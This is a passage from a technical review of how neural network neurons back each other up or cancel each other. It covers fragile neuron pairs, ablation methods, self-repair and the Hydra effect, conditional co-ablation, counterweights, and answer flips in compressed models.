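where w is their shared list of incoming weights, c is the sum of their outgoing weights, and σ′ is the slope of σ. The vector v points along the remaining difference between their incoming weights, scaled up by the outgoing weights. The slope acts as a gate on v·x, much as the gate does in the gated neurons of language models.

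A search for duplicates would select the pair in the example. The incoming weights have a cosine of 0.99995, and if p and q are independent and vary equally, the activations are almost perfectly correlated. The two neurons are also nearly always on together, so the pair would pass both of Plate and colleagues' tests for merging. But merging them leaves an outgoing weight near zero, so the network loses q. Srinivas and Babu's saliency would be a better warning, because the large outgoing weights raise the pair's score to 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.

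A pair of neurons counted as a channel if the cosine similarity between their incoming weights was above 0.999, the network's weights were very large overall, and more than 90% of the late training updates ran along the channel. Channels were more common when the target function was rough. They appeared in every hidden layer of deeper networks, and some involved three or more neurons. Networks with channels reached about the same loss as networks without them.

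Exact duplicates were much rarer. In very small networks whose neurons had no biases, between 10% and 30% of training runs ended with two neurons with identical incoming weights. With biases, such duplicates almost disappeared. So in these experiments, a closely matching pair was more likely to be fragile than a true duplicate.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger networks. Martinelli and colleagues used almost no weight decay, since they penalized large weights only when the overall size of the weights passed 1,000. Most of their experiments used smooth activation functions, and for ReLUs they mainly showed that a channel can exist. They expected to find channels in the hidden layers of transformers and in large image networks, but had not yet counted them there.

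Neurons may also cancel each other without computing anything useful. In *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) trained a network with two layers of ten neurons to compute the cosine function, then deleted neurons one by one according to an estimate of each neuron's effect on the error. The error rose sharply over several deletions and fell back to zero after the sixth. They inferred from the error curve, rather than from the neurons' weights, that the deleted neurons had been cancelling one another's influence and that the output recovered once the whole group was gone. It is hard to see what else would bring the error back to zero. Such a group fits Gedeon and Harris's class of neurons that have no effect when they act together.

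Cancellation can also happen further downstream. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, examined a neuron in a digit classifier that was strongly active on images of the digit 3 but hardly changed the score for 3. They calculated the contribution of all 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score. Many paths contributed strongly, but the positive and negative contributions cancelled out. They chose this neuron because its activation and contribution differed so much, so it is weak evidence of how common such cancellation is. Still, merging neurons further along those paths may be risky, since a small error on one path could stop the contributions from cancelling.

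There is evidence that adjacent layers in language models partly cancel each other. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) cites a finding by Patrawala and colleagues that the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families. This opposition is much weaker than the near-perfect opposition in a fragile pair, and the finding doesn't show whether neurons within one layer cancel each other.

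### Splitting a function to lower a similarity penalty

A similarity penalty could create input-specific pairs by penalizing neurons that respond to the same inputs. Suppose a feature is present in half the inputs, and two identical neurons each have an activation of 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25, which DeCov squares to give a penalty of 0.0625. If each neuron instead responds to a different half of the inputs containing the feature, each is on for a quarter of all inputs, and they are never on together. Their covariance is then 0 − 0.25² = −0.0625, and the penalty is 0.0039, a sixteenth of what it was.

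After the split, each neuron responds in fewer cases and is indispensable there. When the neurons were copies, one could delete either and double the other's outgoing weight to compensate. Now, deleting one loses the feature in half its cases, and increasing the other's weight can't restore it in those cases. A search for similar neurons would also miss the pair, since the correlation between them is now −0.33.

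A penalty may lead to such splits, but this is a conjecture. The network could instead rescale the copies, as described earlier, which could lower DeCov just as much while leaving the neurons identical, or it could use one neuron and leave the other inactive. The table compares these options and includes the variance caused by dropout that keeps half the neurons, with outgoing weights chosen so that the feature always contributes 1.

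| Arrangement | Similarity penalty | Variance from dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| One neuron, with the other unused | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two neurons with half the cases each | 0.0039 | 0.50 |

Splitting is never the best option in this table, because one neuron does as well under dropout and has a lower similarity penalty. A split would need another advantage, such as two specialised neurons detecting tabbies and Siamese cats more accurately than one neuron can detect both. Such a split might improve the network but make it harder to find everything that contributes to recognising cats.

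Research on sparse autoencoders describes two partly similar effects. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small autoencoder is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. In absorption, a broad feature stops responding to certain inputs because a narrower feature represents the broad concept on those inputs. For example, an "animal" feature might respond to every animal except cats because the "cat" feature also encodes that a cat is an animal.

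The second effect occurs because training rewards these autoencoders for using less activation. Suppose the directions for "animal" and "cat" have a length of 1 and are perpendicular. An autoencoder that represents a cat with both features needs a total activation of 2. If the "cat" feature instead points in the combined direction, that feature alone can represent a cat with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a defined family of autoencoder weights, increasing absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while reconstruction stays perfect, provided that the narrower feature sometimes occurs.

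The analogy with a similarity penalty is limited in three ways. The autoencoder's penalty depends on the total activation for each input, so two identical features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength, whereas DeCov penalises such duplication. The absorption proof also needs one feature to be a special case of another, which the split in the table doesn't require. Finally, an autoencoder only changes how researchers describe a trained model, while a penalty during training changes the model itself. The proof shows that a penalty intended to simplify a representation can give a broad detector hidden exceptions, but it doesn't show whether penalties on similar neurons do so.

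Neurons can also appear to divide up inputs when there is no such penalty. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) identifies a neuron in GPT-2 that is inactive on 99.6% of one class of tokens but fires on 80.7% of another, while seven other neurons do roughly the opposite. The neuron and each of the seven were mutually exclusive on 93% to 98% of tokens. But a neuron that rarely fires will seldom fire on the same token as any other, and 220 of 1,000 comparisons exceeded 95.8% exclusivity, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that these neurons share one function.

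### Retraining after removal

Pruned networks usually get further training to recover their accuracy. For example, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) uses a method that repeatedly finds pairs of neurons with similar activations, deletes one of each pair at random, and retrains the rest. The aim is to have distinct neurons for distinct parts of a task, but retraining can change what the remaining neurons do.

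Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, observed such changes in three small language models trained to recognise names. They ranked the neurons by the difference between their responses to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models. In DistilBERT, deletion reduced the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed names and false alarms) from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915.

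Neurons that already responded to related concepts tended to take over the place names. One DistilBERT neuron had responded most strongly to a mix of words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes, its strongest words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron became harder to label because it had gained part of the deleted function and kept part of its own.

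This is direct evidence that functions can move, but Lo and colleagues deleted neurons selected for their importance to a concept, not for their similarity. Their selection was also imperfect, because in DistilGPT2 the F1 score was 0.385 after they deleted the selected neurons and only 0.219 after they deleted the same number at random. They didn't test whether the remaining neurons had come to depend on one another. A lost function could end up split between neurons, with one responding to countries and another to cities, but that is conjecture.

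When the deleted neurons are duplicates, the remaining neurons may have less to take over. In *Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of pruning an image classifier. To see what a filter responded to, they generated the picture that activated it most. After they deleted the filters with the smallest weights and retrained the network, most of the four remaining filters they examined had changed dramatically. One filter's picture changed from a cat to a deer. When they instead grouped filters with similar pictures and deleted the least influential in each group, the filters they displayed kept their functions during retraining, and accuracy fell less.

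That is encouraging for removing similar neurons, but the evidence is weak. Qin and colleagues displayed only a few filters, took the two sets from different layers, and judged the pictures by eye. Also, a picture of what a filter responds to most strongly can't show whether it has started responding to other inputs.

To find where a channel had started, Martinelli and colleagues merged its two neurons by averaging the incoming weights and adding the outgoing ones, then briefly retrained the network. Retraining sometimes led to another channel, though they don't say how often. Merging similar neurons and retraining can therefore produce a new fragile pair, at least in very small networks.

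### Tests that distinguish the pairs

Deleting neurons one at a time can't tell a fragile pair from ordinary near-copies. One also has to delete both and compare the results. Let D₁ and D₂ be the squared changes in the next unit's input, summed over the probe set, from deleting each neuron alone, and let D₁₂ be the squared change from deleting both. The pairwise interaction term is

I = D₁₂ − D₁ − D₂

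For two neurons with outgoing weights a and b, it equals 2ab(h₁·h₂). In the table, the activation vectors have length 1. The first two pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the neurons in the third pair are never active together.

| Pair | D₁ | D₂ | D₁₂ | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies, weights 10 and 9 | 100 | 81 | 359.2 | +178.2 |
| Fragile pair, weights 10 and −9 | 100 | 81 | 2.8 | −178.2 |
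| Input-specific pair, weights 10 and 9 | 100 | 81 | 181 | 0 |

A large negative value indicates that the neurons cancel each other, and a large positive value indicates that they reinforce each other. An input-specific pair gives zero, but so do two unrelated neurons. Detecting an input-specific pair therefore requires deleting each neuron separately and recording which inputs are affected. If the two deletions have the same effect but on different inputs, the neurons may be performing the same function for different inputs. This test works only if the probe set includes both kinds of input.

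Researchers can also calculate the interaction term from the network's final loss. This captures effects beyond the next layer, but the result is harder to interpret because nonlinear functions in later layers can make the term positive or negative even when the two neurons' contributions don't overlap or cancel.

Readjusting a network after deleting a neuron helps to show whether the deletion removed a function or only upset the balance among the remaining neurons. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) does this in small two-layer networks by recalculating the best output weights after each removal. When neurons were removed one by one without this step, the number of parameters that had to remain grew with the network's width. Recalculating the weights eliminated that growth. Evidently, some neurons had seemed necessary only because the output weights had not been adjusted to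 compensate for their removal.

For the near-copies in the table, deleting the second neuron causes an error of 9. Refitting the first neuron's weight reduces this to 1.27, which is 7% of the pair's joint output. The fragile pair's error also falls from 9 to 1.27, but this is 76% of its much smaller joint output. For the input-specific pair, the error stays at 9 after refitting because the first neuron carries no information about the second neuron's cases.

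A less drastic test is to increase one neuron's activation by 1%. Doing this to the first neuron changes the joint output by 6% in the fragile pair, but by only 0.5% in the near-copies. Increasing both activations by 1% changes the output by 1% in either pair. In the example with p and q, a 1% increase in the first neuron's activation adds about p to an output that should be q.

Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, but the weights can narrow the search. Two neurons may work only together if their incoming weights are nearly parallel and their outgoing weights are large and opposite in sign. For ReLUs, each outgoing weight first needs to be multiplied by the length of the neuron's incoming weights, since otherwise its size depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The check also needs to cover every unit in the next layer, because a pair's outputs can cancel in one unit and add up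 in another.

### Whether ordinary training prevents fragile pairs

Weight decay and dropout should discourage large weights that cancel, at least when the two neurons are exact copies. Outgoing weights of 50 and −49 then produce the same output as two weights of ½, but their squares, which weight decay penalizes, add up to 4,901 instead of 0.5. Since the larger weights don't improve the output, any amount of weight decay should gradually remove the cancellation.

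The reply is weaker when the difference between the neurons is useful, because weight decay can then shrink their opposing outgoing weights without eliminating them. In the example with p and q, the network could replace ReLU(p + 0.01q) with ReLU(p + 0.5q) and use outgoing weights of 2 and −2. This would reduce the sum of the squared outgoing weights from 20,000 to 8. The pair would still pass on q when both neurons are on, but it would make mistakes more often when p and q have opposite signs. Martinelli and colleagues expect a similar compromise, in which regularisation stops a pair partway along a channel while it still approximates a gated unit.

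That compromise also makes the neurons less similar. If p and q are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between the neurons' activations falls from nearly 1 to about 0.86. The pair would then not be merged under Plate and colleagues' threshold of 0.99, but would still count as redundant under Singh and Sajjad's threshold of 0.8.

Dropout discourages these pairs more strongly, because it repeatedly removes one neuron without the other. For the pair with weights of 10 and −9, dropout that keeps half the neurons adds a variance of 181 to a joint output whose square is only 2.8. Even for the milder version of the p and q pair, the added variance is about ten times the mean square of its output. But developers often train large language models without dropout, so those models lack this protection.

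Casper and colleagues didn't count cancelling pairs, so the modest effects of regularisers in their networks neither support nor refute the reply. Large weights aren't the problem with input-specific pairs. Dropout favours two copies over a split, as the earlier table shows, but it doesn't favour one general neuron over two specialised ones.

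## What ablation shows and hides when neurons back each other up

The usual evidence that a network can do without a neuron is that ablating it hardly changes the output. The size of that change depends partly on the value the researcher substitutes for the neuron's activation and partly on how other neurons respond.

### Four ways to ablate a neuron

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compare the two usual replacement values, zero and the neuron's average, with two others:

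- Resample ablation, or resampling, uses the activation the neuron has on some other input.
- Peak ablation uses the neuron's most common activation. To find it, they sort recorded activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest one.

A little algebra shows how far these can differ. If a neuron's outgoing weight is 1 and a constant v replaces its activation, the average squared change in the next unit's input is

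variance + (mean − v)²

Mean ablation makes the second term zero, so it causes the smallest squared change of any constant replacement. Zero ablation adds the square of the mean. Resampling from a random input gives twice the variance, because the original and the replacement both vary. The table shows this for a neuron whose activation is always 5 and for one whose activation is 10 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest.

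| Replacement | Always 5 | 10 on a tenth of inputs, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | 10 |
| Mean | 0 | 9 |
| Peak | 0 | 10 |
| Resample | 0 | 18 |

The first neuron carries no information about the input, and one could delete it after adding 5 to the next unit's bias. But it looks more important than the second neuron under zero ablation.

A small squared change can still do harm. The second neuron's mean is 1, an activation it never has, and later layers may respond badly to unfamiliar values. Pochinkov and colleagues suppose that a neuron has a resting activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it. If so, ablation both loses information and puts the rest of the network in an unusual state. They propose peak ablation to limit the harm from that unusual state.

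They tested the four methods by ablating randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads. Ablating half of these neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model, reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with the mean, 48.0% with zero, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampling. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation did about equally well. In RoBERTa, another language model, peak ablation was slightly better than the other two when 50% of the neurons were removed and clearly worse at 90%.

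Most of the neurons they examined had activations spread evenly around zero, so zero, mean and peak were nearly the same value. These values should differ more for ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative and so have a mean above zero unless the neuron is dead. Their resampling was also unusually harsh because it took activations from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, whereas researchers who study a particular task usually resample from a similar prompt.

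### Twelve neurons that matter only when set to zero

The neuron that is always 5 has a close counterpart in a real language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports two experiments on hidden neurons in models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. It is a small study by a single author.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. He picked 12 neurons from two layers based on their estimated and measured effects under zero ablation. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons had a similar effect on reworded questions and cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones.

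The model needed these 12 neurons to supply a roughly constant signal, although by the usual standards they look important for recalling capitals. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. When Yavuz replaced these activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

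For someone who wants to remove neurons, mean ablation is a fairer test than zero ablation, because the neurons' average contribution can be added permanently to the next layer's bias. Mean ablation changed the margin by almost nothing here, but that doesn't show that the 12 neurons are safe to delete. Yavuz changed their activations only at the last token of the prompt, while deleting them would affect every token. Their activations may also vary more on text that isn't about capitals.

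Resampling sometimes does as much damage as zero ablation. In the second experiment, on a different task, Yavuz again used zero ablation to choose neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, but this time their activations depended on the question. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and resampling lowered it by 1.37 times.

### Why removing either of two neurons can change nothing

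Even with a sensible replacement value, ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons that substitute for each other. In the earlier threshold-unit example, either of two identical neurons supplied enough input by itself. Neurons in the same layer don't receive each other's activations, so ablating one doesn't change the other.

A neuron in a later layer can respond to the ablation. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that every later layer can read. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 when some feature is present. Neuron B, in a later layer, reads both the feature and A's output and computes ReLU(feature − A). Each has an outgoing weight of 1 to the output. When the feature is present:

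| Neurons removed | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | – | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 |

Either neuron can be removed alone without any loss, so single ablation gives both a score of zero. The recovery after A's removal is an example of self-repair, in which a behaviour partly or fully survives an ablation because the effects of other components change.

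B would cause trouble for any of the pruning methods described so far. Its activation is zero on every input to the intact network, so it looks like a dead neuron, and no search for similar activations will match it with A. A researcher who scores every neuron once and deletes all those that score zero will delete both A and B, and the network will lose the function. Deleting one of them and then retesting the remaining neurons would show that the other is necessary. The pairwise interaction term from the previous section would also expose the pair, but only if the researcher tested those two neurons together.

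### How self-repair came to light

In the best-known case, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2 in 2022. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. This one completes texts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, the name of the person who receives the drink. Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they named backup name movers, copied the name instead.

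McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They gave it factual statements to complete and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, or how much its own output raised the score of the predicted word. The second was how much that score dropped when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. For most prompts and layers the drop was smaller, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in late layers.

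To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer. In their examples, a single later attention layer had a much larger effect than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several late MLP layers (the layers of hidden neurons), which had lowered the score of the predicted word in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. They note that the compensation was only partial on average.

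They had trained this model without dropout, which would have given it an obvious reason to develop backups.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), they attributed it partly to layer normalisation and partly to a small number of late neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

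Layer normalisation can make it look as if other components have compensated for a removed one when none has. It rescales the running total of the components' outputs to a standard size before the model makes its prediction. Suppose the total has a length of 10 and 4 of that points towards the right word, which gives a score of 4/10, or 0.40. One head supplies 1 of those 4, and removing it also shortens the total to 9. The score falls to 3/9, or 0.33. If the model still divided by the old length, the score would fall to 3/10, or 0.30. Rescaling by the new length therefore makes the drop a third smaller, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

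### Removing the primary heads before testing the others

If a backup is inactive until something else fails, an obvious strategy is to cause the failure first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a score. The researcher supplies a primary set S of components, and the method tests every other component u twice, once with S present and once with S removed:

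score(u) = E(effect of removing u when S is gone) − E(effect of removing u when S is present)

Each effect is a list of changes, one for each vocabulary token's score. E is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Variance makes sense here because adding the same amount to every token's score changes neither the variance nor the prediction.

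In the example above, with A as the primary set, removing B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is gone, so B's score is positive. A useless component scores zero because removing it has no effect in either case. A component that matters equally in both cases also scores zero.

Gong and colleagues prove that the second round of tests is necessary in general. They construct a backup and a useless component with the same activation, the same ablation effect and the same derivative of the output in the intact model, so no score computed from those quantities can distinguish them. They also show that the change in a component's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, which the method doesn't measure separately. For a set of three heads, that sum has seven terms: three for single heads, three for pairs and one for all three together.

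In the indirect-object circuit, removing the three primary heads changed the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, or 11% of the original 2.57. Removing those heads together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore have missed nearly half of what the group contributes.

Gong and colleagues then checked whether their score could find the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

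| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Intact model, ablating one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Intact model, best of four methods | 0.665 |
| Model without the primary heads, best of two methods | 0.767 |
| Comparison of the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Because backups are rare, the high AUC makes the ranking look more accurate than it is. Average precision, which depends on how many false candidates rank above the true ones, was 0.557 for co-ablation, far better than the 0.098 for the best intact-model method. Even so, someone working down the co-ablation list would find a fair number of heads that aren't known backups.

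Removing arbitrary heads didn't work. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at a similar depth that did about as much damage as the real primary set. When they used these as the primary set, the AUC dropped to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. They also removed the primary heads while holding the recovered backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell sharply, which is good evidence that the backups carry out the repair.

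All of these units are attention heads. The score would work just as well for hidden neurons, but finding the primary set would be much harder. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads but 36,864 hidden neurons, and those neurons form about 680 million pairs. Gong and colleagues also used the published circuit to choose which three heads to remove first, but nobody has comparable information for most neurons that a search for duplicates might select.

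### Backups or counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair involves components that were already active before ablation. On their account, a counterweight opposes some earlier neuron in the intact network, and ablating that neuron removes what the counterweight was opposing.

The table compares four kinds of component, each alongside a core neuron that adds 4 to the margin. The last column gives the co-ablation score, computed from squared changes in the margin alone.

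| Component | Margin change if removed first | Margin change if removed after the core | Co-ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 regardless of the core | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Dormant backup, adds 4 minus the core's contribution | 0 | −4 | +16 |
| Counterweight, subtracts half the core's contribution | +2 | 0 | −4 |

With the counterweight, the original margin is 4 − 2 = 2. Removing the core lowers the margin to 0, a drop of 2, so the core seems to contribute 2 instead of 4, even though nothing has taken over its function.

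To tell the two apart, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the core. They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the core consisted of one or two neurons and accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's ability to answer correctly.

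If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then overwriting it with a value v amounts to a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 if the activation stays at a, and −1 if it becomes the partner statement's activation, a′. At 0 the activation is halfway between, so it no longer distinguishes the two statements. Researchers usually don't choose the dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner. Zero ablation then gives the true statement a dose of −1, a complete reversal, and the false one a dose of 1, no change. If the activations are 10 and 9, zero ablation gives the first statement a dose of −19. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but it can also give extreme doses to pairs whose activations are close. Two studies that ablate the same neuron may therefore change its activation in very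 different ways.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of other components further on, by giving each one the activation it has on the partner statement and recording the fall in the margin. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ

where own and γ are fixed numbers for each component (own can differ between true and false statements). They call this the affine law. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component lowers the margin by 1 in the intact model, raises it by 1 when the dose is 0, and raises it by 3 when the dose is −1. A component that switched on only after the core failed would instead have a flat line followed by a rise.

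Ahmad and colleagues selected 81 components because their output weights make words such as "true", "false" and "lie" more or less likely. The components included neurons, parts of attention heads and some combinations of neurons. Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Because of how the components were selected, this proportion is weak evidence about neurons in general.

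A nonzero slope also doesn't prove that the response is linear. To test this, they fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. This makes an abrupt switch unlikely, but they acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit as well. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

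They found that in models with two core neurons, weakening both at low doses changed the later components more than the separate effects of weakening each one added together. This is because when only one was weakened, the other still carried part of the signal. They also found that layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This challenges Rushing and Nanda less than it seems to, because swapping an activation for its partner's need not shorten the running total, whereas deleting a component often does.

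Ahmad and colleagues present their law as the single explanation of self-repair, but their evidence for that is limited. It comes mainly from one task, with the result measured at one token, and from components chosen for their connection to that task. They also tested the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Counterweights are probably a common cause of self-repair, but these experiments can't rule out other causes elsewhere.

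The dispute over dormancy may also be smaller than it looks. Gong and colleagues found the backup heads by looking for positive co-ablation scores, whereas a counterweight that merely falls silent gets a negative score, as in the table. The backup heads must therefore mostly gain influence when the primary heads are removed. But a component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and gains influence steadily as the core weakens, so it fits one definition of a dormant backup and the other account's definition of a counterweight. How much the backup heads contribute before any ablation would separate the two accounts, and single ablation of the intact model could barely identify those heads (AUC 0.603).

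### When different groups change the same answer

Researchers also ablate groups of neurons to show that the group produces some behaviour. A prominent example comes from *Neural networks are already clean*, an essay that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. According to the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, the essay's main claim is that most neurons in large language models each stand for one central concept. In the example, as Yavuz describes it, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle based on *The Lion King*. With 18 neurons associated with the film removed, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. With 18 random neurons removed from the same layers instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

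The experiment shows that the 18 neurons matter to this answer, but not whether all 18 are necessary or whether another group would do. Neel Nanda raised a related doubt about the essay, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but miss what it does in combination with others.

Yavuz's second experiment examined groups of this kind, though not Goodfire's 18 neurons. It used questions that need two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had traced circuits through individual neurons on a similar task. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone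 ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of the 12 neurons.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where 12 random neurons flip it | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Median size of the smallest subset that flips it | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions where two separate subsets each flip it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

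A flip means that the model prefers the first-step answer to the right one. A few neurons were usually enough to cause a flip, and often two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause one. So it would be misleading to say that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer, because a researcher using a slightly different method might have reported four of them, or four others.

Disrupting either of the separate subsets is enough to flip the answer, which is a reason to keep both. If they were backups for each other, the answer would flip only when both were disrupted.

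Adding up the neurons' individual effects explains much of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain three separate groups of four. If the margin is 8, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Among the questions where removing the full group flipped the answer, separate subsets that also flipped it existed for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 and for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data. But we would still expect the margin to matter, because the effects were close to additive, with groups having about 80% of the summed effect of their individual neurons.

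The overwriting inserted activations associated with Simba, but it also destroyed those associated with the full question. When Yavuz instead inserted activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by about 85% to 92% of its original size. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the original activations.

Yavuz cites two studies that found circuits that really are alternatives, each able to produce the behaviour without the other. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that, in small networks trained on toy tasks, several circuits generally reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit can have several interpretations. In 2026, Chen and colleagues found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. One was extremely small, yet no single connection in it was indispensable. Such alternatives are a problem for single ablation, because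 another circuit may still produce the behaviour after part of one is removed.

### What a single ablation says about dropping a neuron

If mean ablation of one neuron hardly changes the outputs on a set of inputs, a researcher may delete that neuron and add its average contribution to the next layer's bias. The network will then behave on those inputs as it did in the test. This holds even if the rest of the network compensated for the ablation, since it will compensate for the deletion in the same way.

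The result doesn't show what would happen if a second neuron were deleted as well. Suppose ablating any one of 100 neurons has no measurable effect. The researcher can delete all 100 if none of them interact, but only 50 if they form pairs like A and B, one from each pair. Single ablations give the same results in both cases. The researcher therefore has to ablate the whole group together before deleting it, or retest the remaining neurons after every deletion. Neither method detects backups that operate only on inputs outside the test set.

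A large effect doesn't prove that a neuron is indispensable either. The neuron may supply only a constant, like Yavuz's 12 on the capital questions, or it may have a near-copy that could take over its outgoing weight.

A smaller network can have the same outputs as the original without showing how the original worked. If a researcher deletes A from the earlier example, B takes over and every output stays the same. Someone who studies the smaller network will correctly report that B detects the feature, even though B did nothing in the original. Much the same would happen in GPT-2. Without its three name movers, it still picks the right name by a similar margin, but it relies on eight backups, which the researcher would then have to explain.

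## How removal changes behaviour that average accuracy does not show

Two networks with equal accuracy can be wrong about different inputs, so accuracy doesn't measure fidelity. If each network classifies 95% of inputs correctly, they may make the same mistakes and agree on every input, or make different ones and disagree on up to 10% of them.

### Changed answers behind equal scores

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, gave the name "flips" to answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, when someone compresses a language model. If a share l of the answers goes from right to wrong and a share g from wrong to right, then

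change in accuracy = g − l
flips = g + l

so the two kinds of flip cancel in the first line and add up in the second. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models often behaved quite differently from the originals at similar accuracy, and that they were significantly worse at writing free-form answers.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured how common this is, using published records of 1,707 comparisons between models on particular tests. The typical share of answers that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In an extreme case, two low-precision versions of one model differed in accuracy by 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics problems, while 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and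 8.5% from wrong to right.

Counting flips still leaves out answers that change from one wrong option to another. These changes don't affect a test score, but they matter to a researcher who wants to explain why the original network gave a particular wrong answer.

A network can also become more or less confident without changing any label. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" one unit above "dog", which amounts to a 73% probability of "cat". If a merger doubles every score, the probability rises to 88%. The network may then be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities no longer match how often it is right. The lost variance described earlier can have the opposite effect and make a network less confident. To capture such changes, Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence along with flips. For one input it is

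KL = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and the smaller network give to output y. It is zero only if the two networks give every output the same probability.

### A rare input that separates two similar neurons

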